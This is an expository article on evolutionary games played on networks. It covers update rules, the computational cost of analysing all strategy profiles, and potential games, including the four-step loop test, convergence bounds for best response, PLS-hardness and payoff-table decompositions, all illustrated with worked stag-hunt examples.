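# Making evolutionary games on networks tractable: restricted strategy sets, potential games and the limits of each

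## Evolutionary games on networks and why they are hard to compute

An evolutionary game on a network is a model in which many players repeatedly play a game with their neighbours and revise their strategies by a simple rule. Classical game theory assumes that players can work out their best action however complicated the situation. Evolutionary game theory instead models animals with inherited behaviour, or people who go by habit, trial and copying, and studies where the population ends up after many rounds. In the early models, any player could meet any other at random. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the players on a square lattice, where each meets only those next to it, and found that cooperation could survive there in a game where it normally dies out. A large literature followed in physics, biology and control engineering, and *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and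 Fáth, reviews roughly its first fifteen years.

A well-mixed population can be described by the share of players using each strategy. On a network, it also matters who is connected to whom, so a full description has to list every player's strategy. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of players, so general results usually rest on a simplifying assumption. Two common approaches are to limit or redefine the strategies open to the players, and to require that a single function, called a potential, capture every player's incentives.

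### The parts of the model

The players are the nodes of the network, and each plays the same two-player game with every player it is linked to. *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) defines a model by its network, its two-player game, and the rule by which players update their strategies.

A stag hunt will serve as the example throughout. Two hunters can go after a stag together, which takes both of them, or each can settle for a hare. Call the cooperative choice C and the safe one D. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

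| | Neighbour plays C | Neighbour plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 1 | −0.6 |
| Player plays D | 0.5 | 0 |

The game is symmetric because both players have this payoff table. The better reply to C is C (a payoff of 1, against 0.5 for D), and the better reply to D is D (0, against −0.6 for C).

A player uses one strategy against all its neighbours, and its payoff is commonly defined as either the sum or the average of what it earns on each link. The definition hardly matters when a player compares its own strategies, because dividing every payoff by the number of neighbours does not change their order. It does matter when players compare payoffs with each other, because summing favours those with many links.

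Suppose a player has d neighbours, of whom c play C. Playing C earns c − 0.6(d − c) and playing D earns 0.5c, so C earns 1.1c − 0.6d more. C is therefore the better choice when more than 6/11 of the neighbours, about 55%, play C.

A strategy profile is a list of every player's current strategy. A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone ("pure" means that nobody randomises). In the stag hunt, everyone playing C is a pure Nash equilibrium on any network, and so is everyone playing D. Some networks have others, such as two triangles of players joined by one link. If one triangle plays C and the other plays D, no player gains by switching, because even the two players at the ends of the link play the same strategy as two of their three neighbours.

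### One player's revision under three rules

In an example network of four players, players 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and player 4 is linked only to player 1. Players 2 and 3 currently play C, players 1 and 4 play D, and player 1 gets the chance to revise its strategy.

Under best response, a player switches to the strategy with the highest payoff against its neighbours' current strategies. Player 1's neighbours play C, C and D. Playing C would earn 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 and playing D would earn 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, so player 1 switches to C. The rule is short-sighted because it does not account for what the neighbours may do next.

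Logit choice allows for mistakes. The player chooses each strategy with a probability that rises exponentially with its payoff, so player 1 picks C with probability

exp(1.4/K) / (exp(1.4/K) + exp(1/K)).

The noise level K sets how often players err. Player 1 picks C 98% of the time at K = 0.1, 73% at K = 0.4 and 52%, almost at random, at K = 4. As K approaches zero, the rule becomes best response. With noise, the payoff convention affects even a player's own choice. Averaging payoffs reduces player 1's gain from C from 0.4 to 0.13, which lowers the 73% at K = 0.4 to 58%.

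Under imitation, a player instead compares its own payoff with a neighbour's, and copies the neighbour more often when the neighbour earns more. Players 2 and 3 each earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and player 4 earns 0, while player 1, still playing D, earns 1. In the simplest version, a player copies only a neighbour who earned more, so player 1 keeps D. In a smoothed version that Szabó and Fáth describe, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + exp(gap/K)), where the gap is the player's own payoff minus the neighbour's. At K = 0.4, player 1 would copy player 2 in about 18% of comparisons between them.

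So best response and imitation move the same player in the same position in opposite directions. They can also stop at different profiles. Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, so a population in which everyone plays alike stays that way, whether or not the profile is an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff, imitators who all cooperate go on cooperating, but a single player using best response would defect at once.

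### Who revises when

A model must also specify when players revise their strategies. In asynchronous updating one player revises at a time, and in synchronous updating all revise at once. This choice can change the outcome, as the four players above show when they use best response. If player 1 revises first, it switches to C, player 4 (whose only neighbour now plays C) follows, and everyone ends on C. If player 2 revises first, it sees only half its neighbours playing C, which is below the 55% threshold, so it switches to D and everyone ends on D. If all four revise together, only player 1 plays C after the first round, only player 4 after the second, and nobody after the third.

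Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran Nowak and May's lattice simulation with asynchronous updating and got different evolutionary paths. They argued that a simulation of a real system with no global clock should update asynchronously. The size of the effect depends on the update rule, though. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, compared synchronous and asynchronous updating on lattices where each player has eight neighbours, for stag hunts and for snowdrift games (in which the best reply is to do the opposite of one's opponent). When players copied a neighbour who had a higher payoff, with probability proportional to the difference in payoffs, the outcomes were virtually identical.

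Under best response, the timing of updates does not change the equilibria. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022) explains that every player is satisfied at an equilibrium, so it does not matter how many revise at once. However, synchronous updating can add cycles. For example, two linked players in the stag hunt, one playing C and the other D, will swap strategies forever if they revise together, but will agree after one move if they revise in turn.

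### Counting the profiles

With n players and k strategies there are kⁿ profiles. Four players with two strategies have 16, few enough to trace by hand. Under synchronous best response on the small network above, 12 of the 16 end with everyone on D, two end with everyone on C, and two alternate forever. In the four profiles with exactly three cooperators, the outcome depends on which player defects. If player 4 defects, everyone ends on C. If player 1 defects, everyone ends on D. If player 2 or player 3 defects, those two players alternate as the lone defector forever. The mean-field approximations common in this literature track only the share of cooperators, so they would give the same result for all four profiles.

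The profile transition matrix records how a networked game moves from one profile to the next. Each column stands for a current profile, each row for a possible next one, and each entry is the probability of that move. If the rule involves no chance, every column holds a single 1. A 1 on the diagonal marks a profile that stays the same. The square of the matrix gives the moves over two steps, its cube the moves over three, and so on. *Matrix-Based Method for the Analysis and Control of Networked Evolutionary Games* (2023), a survey of this approach, works through a four-player game under imitation. Four of its 16 profiles stay the same, namely the two uniform ones and the two in which players 1 and 2 use one strategy and players 3 and 4 the other. Of the other 12 profiles, six eventually lead to each uniform profile.

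The matrix contains every possible history, while a simulation samples only some of them, so a test on the matrix amounts to a proof. But the matrix can be very large. Thirty players with two strategies each have 2³⁰ profiles, or 1,073,741,824, so their matrix has 2⁶⁰ entries, more than a billion billion. With three strategies each, they have about 206 trillion profiles.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Aggregation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics on Large-Scale Weighted Networks*, estimate that typical tests, such as whether the players can reach a common strategy, take on the order of k³ⁿ operations. The 3 in the exponent arises because multiplying two N × N matrices in the ordinary way takes about N³ steps. With two strategies, each extra player multiplies the work by eight, so a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about one second for 20 players and about 39 years for 30. Some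 tests take even more work, such as checking whether outside control can steer the players from any profile to any other, which takes on the order of k⁴ⁿ operations. Wang and Wu conclude that such tests cannot handle more than thirty players in reasonable time, even with two strategies, and the 2023 survey gives about the same figure.

The limit of thirty players comes from the method rather than the games themselves. When the rule involves no chance, a program can store one successor for each profile and follow the chain. The work is roughly proportional to the number of profiles, so a billion profiles is manageable. The number of profiles still grows exponentially with the number of players, so this allows perhaps ten more players.

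Specialised solvers can handle much larger games when they answer a single question. A two-strategy game with a deterministic rule is a Boolean network, a system of on/off variables that update one another. Kabir (2025), in *Scalable Counting of Minimal Trap Spaces and Fixed Points in Boolean Networks*, estimates how many minimal trap spaces such networks have. These are the smallest regions the system cannot leave, where each region is defined by fixing some variables and leaving the others free. The solver handled networks of up to 4,000 variables without building the full matrix, but it returned an answer for only 364 of 645 test networks within the time and memory allowed. Its answers are approximate and cover only one property of the dynamics. Counting the strategy profiles that the rule leaves unchanged is #P-complete in general, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of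 its kind.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the games, so no change of method would remove it. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) proves that deciding whether a game on a network has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, even if no player has more than three neighbours or three strategies. A fast general method would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. The proof translates a logical formula into a game, with one player for each variable and one for each clause, and sets the payoffs so that the equilibria correspond one to one with the ways of making the formula true. Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium is easy, because it only requires testing whether any player would get a higher payoff from another strategy. Finding an equilibrium is hard in general, but becomes easy if each player's payoffs come as a table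 over its neighbours' choices and the network is close enough to a tree.

The games in that proof are much more general than the stag hunt. Players have different payoff tables, and a player's payoff can depend on the combination of its neighbours' choices, whereas in the stag hunt it is the sum of the payoffs from each link. When every link has the same stag hunt, an equilibrium is obvious. The difficulty of the general problem depends heavily on the assumptions about payoffs, and the simplifications rely on them.

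### Two simplifications and four meanings of "tractable"

Restricting players to two strategies simplifies their incentives, although 30 players still have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of strategies. With two strategies and the same game on every link, a player's best response depends only on the share of neighbours playing C, and the payoff table reduces to a threshold such as 6/11. Redefining strategies so that players can choose a separate one for each neighbour can also help. This gives each player more strategies, but under best response each link becomes a small game of its own.

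A potential works on the incentives directly. In general there are as many payoff functions as players, and each player's move changes the landscape in which the others are trying to climb. An exact potential is one function of the profile that changes by exactly the payoff change of whichever player switches, so that all the players climb the same fixed landscape. Szabó and Fáth describe games with this property as an exception rather than the rule. (A different approach, the one Wang and Wu take, shrinks the network by grouping players who behave alike.)

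When a paper calls a class of network games tractable because of such an assumption, it may mean any of four things, and a result of one kind often does not imply the next.

- An equilibrium exists. For the stag hunt this is obvious, and for the games of Gottlob and colleagues it is NP-complete to decide.
- The dynamics reach an equilibrium. The two players who swap strategies forever have two equilibria within one move of them and never arrive at either.
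- The dynamics reach it soon. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023), which concerns players who prefer to differ from their neighbours, treats the existence of an equilibrium and the speed of best response as separate problems. The gap between arriving and arriving soon can be very wide. Under noisy imitation a finite population sooner or later ends up uniform, but the waiting time increases very rapidly with the number of players.
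- The long-run distribution can be written down. Under logit choice every strategy always has some chance of being picked, so the players never settle and there is no final profile to find. The useful answer is the share of time the population spends in each profile. For thirty players that means a billion numbers, so it takes a formula to state them at all.

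## Potential functions: what they are, how to test for one and what they guarantee

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named and defined potential games in 1996. Their idea resembles potential energy in physics, where one function determines the force on every particle.

### Three kinds of potential

An exact potential P gives each strategy profile a number. Whenever one player switches and everyone else stays put, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If player i switches from x to y while the others play s, then

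P(y, s) − P(x, s) = uᵢ(y, s) − uᵢ(x, s),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The equation has to hold for every player, every pair of strategies and every combination of strategies among the others. Nobody receives P as a payoff, and only differences in P matter. Adding a constant to P therefore changes nothing, and any two exact potentials of the same game differ only by a constant.

With a weighted potential, each player i has a fixed positive number wᵢ, and when that player alone switches strategy, P changes by wᵢ times the change in their payoff. For example, if one hunter in a stag hunt counts meat in kilograms and the other in pounds, the game has no exact potential because the two hunters' payoff changes are on different scales, but it still has a weighted one.

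An ordinal potential only has to rise, by any amount, whenever a switch benefits the player who makes it. (Monderer and Shapley's definition also requires the converse, that a switch which raises P benefits the player. They call the one-way version a generalized ordinal potential.) *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (Szabó and Borsos, 2015) shows that adding a small amount of matching pennies to a game with an exact potential can produce such a game. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the two hunters add a side bet, so that the first collects 0.1 from the second when their strategies match and pays 0.1 when they differ. The bet raises or lowers the gain from each switch by 0.2. The smallest gain from a profitable switch in the stag hunt was 0.5, so every profitable switch is still profitable and the old potential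 still rises with it, though no longer by the amount the player gains. A bet above 0.25 would reverse one of the switches.

Every exact potential is also a weighted potential, with all weights equal to one, and every weighted potential is also ordinal.

### The four-step loop test

Writing down a potential is one way to prove that it exists, but Monderer and Shapley also found a test that needs only the payoffs. Pick two players and two strategies for each, and hold everyone else fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. At each step, record the payoff change of the player who moved. The game has an exact potential if and only if the four changes add up to zero around every such loop. In the stag hunt, starting with both players on D, the loop looks like this:

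| Switch | Payoff before | Payoff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes from D to C, against D | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Player 2 goes from D to C, against C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Player 1 goes back to D, against C | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player 2 goes back to D, against D | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

The changes add up to zero, so the game passes the test. Matching pennies with a stake of 1 fails it. The losing player can always gain 2 by switching, which makes the other player the loser. Four switches bring the players back to where they started, with a total change of +8. The game can't have even an ordinal potential, because the potential would have to rise with each switch and still end at its starting value.

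A game with an exact potential must pass the test, because P returns to its old value when the profile does. The converse must also cover longer loops. Suppose that all four-step loops add up to zero. If two players move one after the other, swapping their moves leaves the total unchanged, because the two orders together make up a four-step loop. In any longer loop, we can keep swapping neighbouring moves until all of player 1's moves come first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Each player then starts and ends at the same strategy while the others stand still, so its changes cancel. Every loop therefore adds up to zero, and the total change between two profiles does not depend on the route. We can then define P by setting it to 0 at one profile and, at every other profile, to the total change along any route from there.

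Many of the loops are redundant. Two players with ten strategies each have 2,025 four-step loops, but by Szabó and Borsos's count, checking 81 independent ones is enough to test for a potential. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*, reach the same minimum by subtracting one player's payoff from the other's in each cell of the table and comparing every cell with the last row and column. Hino's earlier version (2011) compares neighbouring cells and needs the same number of checks.

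The number of checks falls much further for a network game. With 30 players and two strategies there are about 117 billion four-step loops, but nearly all of them need no separate check when a player's payoff is the sum of what it earns on its links. If the two players in a loop are not linked, neither one's payoff change depends on what the other does, so the changes cancel when they switch back. If they are linked, their earnings from all other neighbours cancel in the same way. It is therefore enough to test the two-player game on each link, and when every link has the same game, one test covers the whole network. Symmetric games with two strategies always pass, but most symmetric games with three or more fail.

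### Adding up the links

The test tells us that the stag hunt has a potential, and the same payoff changes supply its values. Set the value for DD to 0. When one player moves to C against D, its payoff falls from 0 to −0.6, so the value for CD (and, by symmetry, for DC) is −0.6. When the remaining player moves to C against C, its payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, so the value for CC is −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. These three numbers are the pair potential of the game:

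| | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | −0.6 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Two hunters who both play C earn 1 each, the best outcome for both, yet CC has a lower potential than DD. This is because the potential reflects only each hunter's incentive to stay or switch, and a hunter loses 0.5 by leaving CC but 0.6 by leaving DD.

The potential of a whole network is the sum of the pair potentials over its links. On a path of three players, in which player 2 has a link to each of the others, the eight profiles have the following values:

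| Players 1, 2, 3 | Link 1–2 | Link 2–3 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| D D D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C D D | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| D D C | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| D C D | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| C D C | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| C C D | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| D C C | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| C C C | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

In the profile CDC, player 2 earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and would earn 1 + 1 = 2 by switching to C. The switch also raises the potential by 1, from −1.2 to −0.2. In CCD, player 2 earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and would earn 0.5 by switching to D, which raises the potential by the same 0.1, from −0.7 to −0.6.

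The sum of the pair potentials is a potential for the whole game because a player who switches affects only its own links. On each of those links, the pair potential changes by exactly what the player gains or loses there, and the other terms stay the same. The argument does not depend on the shape of the network. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) states the result for a network stag hunt on any undirected graph, where each link counts for both players it joins. The result can fail if links are one-way, and averaging payoffs over neighbours instead of summing them gives a weighted potential rather than an exact one.

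Ordinal potentials do not add up in this way. A player who switches strategy may gain on one link and lose on another. Whether the player's total payoff rises then depends on the sizes of the two changes, which an ordinal potential does not preserve. A network game may therefore have no ordinal potential even if the game on every link has one.

### Why best response comes to rest

Every finite game with a potential function has a pure Nash equilibrium, and asynchronous best response reaches one, provided that every player who could gain eventually gets a turn. To see why, suppose that players revise one at a time and switch only when they gain by it. Each switch raises the potential, so no profile can occur twice. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching has to stop. It can stop only at a profile where no player gains by switching alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. This covers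 the first two meanings of "tractable", existence and arrival.

An ordinal potential is enough for the proof. Players need not choose their best strategy, since any improvement raises the potential, and the order of revision can be random, fixed or even chosen to delay convergence. However, players must keep their strategy when switching would gain them nothing. For example, a stag hunter with eleven neighbours, six of them on C, is indifferent, and if it switched anyway, the potential would not change and the argument would fail.

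It also follows that the pure equilibria are exactly the local maxima of the potential, meaning the profiles whose potential no single switch can raise. In the table for the path, these are DDD at 0 and CCC at −0.2. From DCD, for example, player 1 can gain by joining player 2 on C, which raises the potential from −1.2 to −0.7. Player 2 can then gain by switching to D, which raises it to −0.6. Player 1, now facing D, switches back to D, which raises it to 0. Player 1 has switched twice, so the guarantee does not mean that each player switches only once. If player 3 had moved second instead of player 2, everyone would have ended on C.

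### What the guarantee leaves open

The equilibrium need not be unique. The two triangles joined by a link have seven links in all. The potential is 0 when everyone plays D, −0.7 when everyone plays C, and −0.9 when one triangle plays C and the other plays D. All three profiles are local maxima of the potential.

The profile with the highest potential need not be efficient. In the stag hunt, all-D has the highest potential on any network, yet everyone would earn more if all played C. *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* works through a Prisoner's Dilemma with four players in a ring. In each pairing, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. The potential is 4 when everyone defects and −8 when everyone cooperates, so the players move towards all defecting, where each earns 2, and away from all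 cooperating, where each would earn 6. An engineer who can choose the payoffs may instead start from a goal for the whole system and look for payoffs that make that goal the potential. The same paper gives a condition for when payoffs that depend only on each player's neighbourhood can do this.

In the stag hunt, the pair potential alone determines which uniform profile has the higher potential. Szabó and Borsos give the pair potential for general payoffs. Let the payoff be 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, T for playing D against C, and S for playing C against D. If the potential of DD is set to 0, the potential of CC is 1 − T + S, which is positive when S is greater than T − 1. In the example, T is 0.5 and S is −0.6, so the potential of CC is −0.1 and all-D has the higher potential. If S were −0.4, the potential of CC would be +0.1 and all-C would have the highest potential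 on every network. Best response would still stop at either profile, but the difference matters when players make errors.

The proof does not cover synchronous updating, because the potential tracks a player's payoff change only when the other players keep their strategies fixed. The two linked stag hunters who swap C and D forever have a potential of −0.6 throughout. If only the player on D switched, it would gain 0.5 and the potential would rise to −0.1. If only the player on C switched, it would gain 0.6 and the potential would rise to 0. When both switch at once, neither gets the expected gain and the potential stays at −0.6. In the four-player network, the potential likewise stays at −1.4 while players 2 and 3 alternate as the lone defector.

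### Counting the steps

A process that must stop could still take a very long time, because it could in principle pass through a large share of the profiles without repeating one. In the stag hunt, the potential rules this out. Each link contributes between −0.6 and 0, so on a network with m links the potential lies between −0.6m and 0. All payoffs are multiples of 0.1, so each profitable switch raises the potential by at least 0.1, and there can be at most 0.6m/0.1 = 6m switches. Thirty players in a ring have 30 links and over a billion profiles, but they stop after at most 180 switches. Ten thousand players on a square lattice that wraps around at the edges have 20,000 links and stop after at most 120,000 switches, an average of 12 per player. The true number is usually smaller. On the three-player path, for example, the bound is 12 but the longest sequence has three switches.

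These figures count only switches, not turns in which a player keeps its strategy. If each turn goes to a random player, the chance of picking one who would switch is at least 1 in n as long as any such player remains. The expected wait for each switch is therefore at most n turns, so the whole process takes at most 6mn turns on average.

The bound 6m relies on convenient payoffs, but a similar argument works for any payoffs if every link has the same symmetric game with an exact potential. With two strategies, the potential depends only on how many links are of type CC, CD and DD. There are (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 ways to divide m links among three types, so the potential has at most that many values, and each profitable switch moves it to a higher one. With any fixed number of strategies k, there are k(k + 1)/2 types of link and the number of switches is still at most polynomial in m. Sequences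 of profitable switches therefore can't be exponentially long when every link has the same game.

### Links of different strengths

The bound no longer holds when each link can have its own payoffs. If link strengths double from one link to the next, for example, the range of the potential grows exponentially with the number of links, while a single switch may still raise it only slightly.

The standard example is local max-cut. The problem is to divide the players of a network with weighted links into two groups so that no single player can increase the weight of the cut, which is the total weight of the links between the groups, by changing sides. This is also an anti-coordination game in which each player chooses a side and earns the weights of its links to players on the other side. When a player moves, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the weight of the cut, so that weight is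 an exact potential and its local maxima are the pure equilibria. If the link weights are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of the number of players, the earlier argument applies and the players settle quickly. With weights of arbitrary size, the best general methods known may take exponential time.

Such tasks belong to the class PLS, short for polynomial local search, which *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) describes as the class of problems that require finding a local optimum. One can quickly compute the value of a solution and quickly find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. A local optimum always exists, so the only question is how long it takes to find one. A problem is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. The first example was FLIP, in which one is given a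 logical circuit that turns a string of bits into a number and must find a string whose number can't be improved by changing a single bit. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis later showed that local max-cut is PLS-complete too. As *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) explains, their proof also implies that on some networks the players need exponentially many moves.

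PLS-completeness implies that no method can always find an equilibrium quickly, assuming that PLS contains problems with no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproven. The exponentially long sequences are proven without this assumption, but they concern only players who improve one at a time. Either result can hold without the other. In local max-cut, every sequence of improvements takes at most on the order of n² steps when no player has more than three neighbours. With four neighbours, there are networks and starting profiles from which every sequence is exponentially long. Local max-cut is known to be PLS-complete from five neighbours upwards, and the case of four is still open.

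Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, looked at how the shape of the network affects the count. In their setting each player has two strategies, the links may have any weights, and players may also have private preferences for one strategy. (With private preferences, exponentially long sequences are already possible when nobody has more than three neighbours.) The table gives the number of steps in the worst case, for the slowest order of moves, for an order in which the player with the largest gain always moves first, and for the quickest order:

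| Network of n players | Slowest order | Largest gain first | Quickest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one centre, no other links) | about n² | 2(n − 1) | n |
| Tree (no closed loops) | n(n + 1)/2 | about n² | n |
| Triangles that all share one player | exponential | not settled | at most 3n − 1 |
| Certain networks with four neighbours each at most | exponential | exponential | exponential |

The third row is the new result. With 41 players arranged in 20 triangles around a common centre, one order of moves takes 10,231 steps, while another reaches an equilibrium from the same start in at most 122. The long route is possible because each switch by the central player changes all the other players' incentives and can lead them to reverse moves they have just made. So the order in which players revise their strategies can affect how long they take to reach an equilibrium, though it cannot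 prevent them from reaching one.

### More strategies and random payoffs

In what computer scientists call network coordination games, the two players on a link always receive the same payoff, but each link may have its own payoff table, and the players need not prefer to match. The sum of all link payoffs is an exact potential. The stag hunt can be put in this form by replacing both players' payoffs on each link with the pair potential, which leaves their incentives unchanged. Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding a pure equilibrium of such a game is PLS-complete. This holds even with two strategies per player, since local max-cut is a special case.

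Additional strategies can make best response slower on simple networks. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) places 2n + 1 players with five strategies each along a line and chooses the payoffs so that, from a given start, exactly one switch is profitable at every point until the end. The players therefore have only one possible route, which takes 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 steps, or 8,388,601 with 41 players. A computer can find the best profile on a line quickly by working from one end to the other and keeping the best partial result for each strategy of the latest player, but players who only react to their neighbours cannot use this shortcut. With two strategies, a line needs at most on the order of n² steps. With three, a long route exists on some lines, but it is an open question whether every route can be long with three or four strategies.

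Allowing players to randomise does not remove the difficulty. In a mixed equilibrium, players choose strategies with certain probabilities. Every pure equilibrium counts as a mixed one, and there may be others. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proved that finding an exact mixed equilibrium is still hard, even with two strategies per player. The problem is complete for CLS, the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD captures the search for mixed equilibria in general games. CLS-completeness is a somewhat weaker form of hardness than PLS-completeness, but the result settled a question open since 2011.

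These are all worst cases, and the constructions depend on finely tuned payoffs. In the five-strategy line, the payoffs grow a hundredfold with every two players, so with 41 players the largest exceed 10⁴². A small disturbance would destroy most such designs. Smoothed analysis makes this precise by letting an adversary choose the game, adding slight random noise to each payoff, and counting the steps that players need with high probability over the noise.

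*Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2018) applies smoothed analysis to network coordination games. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the potential stays between −n² and n², so a long sequence of improving switches must include many tiny gains. With random payoffs, any one gain is unlikely to be positive but smaller than a small number ε, and the chance that r independent gains are all this small is at most (φε)ʳ, where φ measures how concentrated the noise is. However, there are many possible sequences, and gains within a sequence can depend on one another when the same players keep switching back and forth. Most of the proof shows that enough of the gains are independent to outweigh the number of sequences. With high probability, every sufficiently long run of switches therefore includes at least one gain of ε or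 more, and the potential's limited range allows only a limited number of such gains.

When every pair of players has a link and the number of strategies is fixed, the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, whatever the order of moves. Boodaghians and colleagues' proof of this bound needs noise on every possible link, including links between players who do not interact. On arbitrary networks they prove only a quasi-polynomial bound, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The 2023 paper on 3-FLIP shows that if up to three players may change sides at once in local max-cut, the number of steps can exceed every fixed power of n even with noise.

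## Why two strategies always give a potential and three usually do not

Every symmetric game with two strategies passes the four-step loop test, as the stag hunt did. The loop starts with both players playing D. Player 1 switches to C, player 2 switches to C, player 1 returns to D, and player 2 returns to D. The first and last moves are both made against D. Because both players read their payoffs from the same table, the payoff changes from these two moves cancel. The two middle moves are both made against C and cancel in the same way. This holds for any four payoffs, so every Prisoner's Dilemma, snowdrift game and stag hunt has an exact potential, and on a network the potentials of the links add up as before.

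The cancellation depends on both players switching between the same two strategies. With three strategies, player 1 can switch between strategies 1 and 2 while player 2 switches between 2 and 3. Their moves then no longer pair off, so the payoff changes need not cancel.

### One condition for every three strategies

Write A₁₂ for the payoff of strategy 1 against strategy 2, and so on. Starting with player 1 on strategy 1 and player 2 on strategy 2, the loop looks like this:

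| Switch | Change in the mover's payoff |
|---|---|
| Player 2 goes from 2 to 3, against 1 | A₃₁ − A₂₁ |
| Player 1 goes from 1 to 2, against 3 | A₂₃ − A₁₃ |
| Player 2 goes back to 2, against 2 | A₂₂ − A₃₂ |
| Player 1 goes back to 1, against 2 | A₁₂ − A₂₂ |

A₂₂ drops out of the sum, and the game passes the test if

A₁₂ − A₂₁ + A₂₃ − A₃₂ + A₃₁ − A₁₃ = 0.

Szabó and Borsos show that this is the only condition a symmetric three-strategy game has to meet to have a potential. The lead of strategy 1 over strategy 2 is A₁₂ − A₂₁, which is how much more the player on 1 earns than the player on 2 when the two meet. If 1 leads 2 by three points and 2 leads 3 by four, the condition requires 1 to lead 3 by seven. The condition holds when each strategy can be given a score so that every lead equals the difference between the two strategies' scores. Payoffs between players on the same strategy do not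 matter.

The scores also give the number of conditions for larger games. With n strategies there are n(n − 1)/2 leads but only n − 1 free scores, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The scores must match the remaining (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 leads with no freedom to adjust. This gives 0 conditions for two strategies, 1 for three, 3 for four and 36 for ten. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, get the same number by counting dimensions. A symmetric game with ten strategies has 100 payoffs, and the games with an exact potential form a family with 64 free parameters, which leaves 36 conditions. Ten strategies contain 120 triples, but it is enough to check the 36 that include strategy 1.

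Most games with three or more strategies fail these conditions because each one is an exact equation. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of satisfying even one condition. A game that satisfies a condition stops doing so if any one of the six payoffs in that equation changes.

Some games in the research literature also fail the condition. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (2025) studies a game in which each of two players can cooperate to produce a benefit b for both, defect, or use an individual solution. Cooperating costs c if both do it and 2c if only one does. The individual solution costs c_I and gives a payoff of b − c_I whatever the other player does. With the strategies in that order, the left side of the condition is −b, so the game has no exact potential, whatever the costs.

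### Four parts of a payoff table

We can use the condition to check whether a potential exists, but not to find what in the game prevents one. Several groups have identified the obstacle by splitting the payoff table into simpler tables that add up to it. In *Orthogonal elementary interactions for bimatrix games*, Szabó and Király (2025) give a method for doing this that needs only averages.

As an example, take a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third strategy, L for loner. A loner declines to play, and both players then receive 2. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

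| | Neighbour plays D | Neighbour plays C | Neighbour plays L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays D | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Player plays C | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Player plays L | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The nine payoffs average 3. The D row averages 4, so playing D earns 1 more than average, and this part depends on the player's own strategy. The C column averages 6, so facing a cooperator earns 3 more than average, and this part depends on the neighbour's strategy. Subtracting the overall average and the parts for its row and column from each payoff leaves a remainder, which is 9 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 2 for D against C and −1 for C against D.

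The last step compares each cell with its mirror image, the cell with the two strategies swapped. The average of the two remainders is the coordination part, here 0.5 for both cells. Half their difference is the cyclic part, here +1.5 for D against C and −1.5 for C against D. The whole table splits as follows:

| Player, neighbour | Payoff | Average | Own strategy | Neighbour's strategy | Coordination | Cyclic |
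|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, D | 1 | 3 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| D, C | 9 | 3 | +1 | +3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| D, L | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| C, D | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| C, C | 7 | 3 | 0 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| C, L | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| L, D | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| L, C | 2 | 3 | −1 | +3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| L, L | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The cyclic column is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1.5, in which D beats C, C beats L and L beats D.

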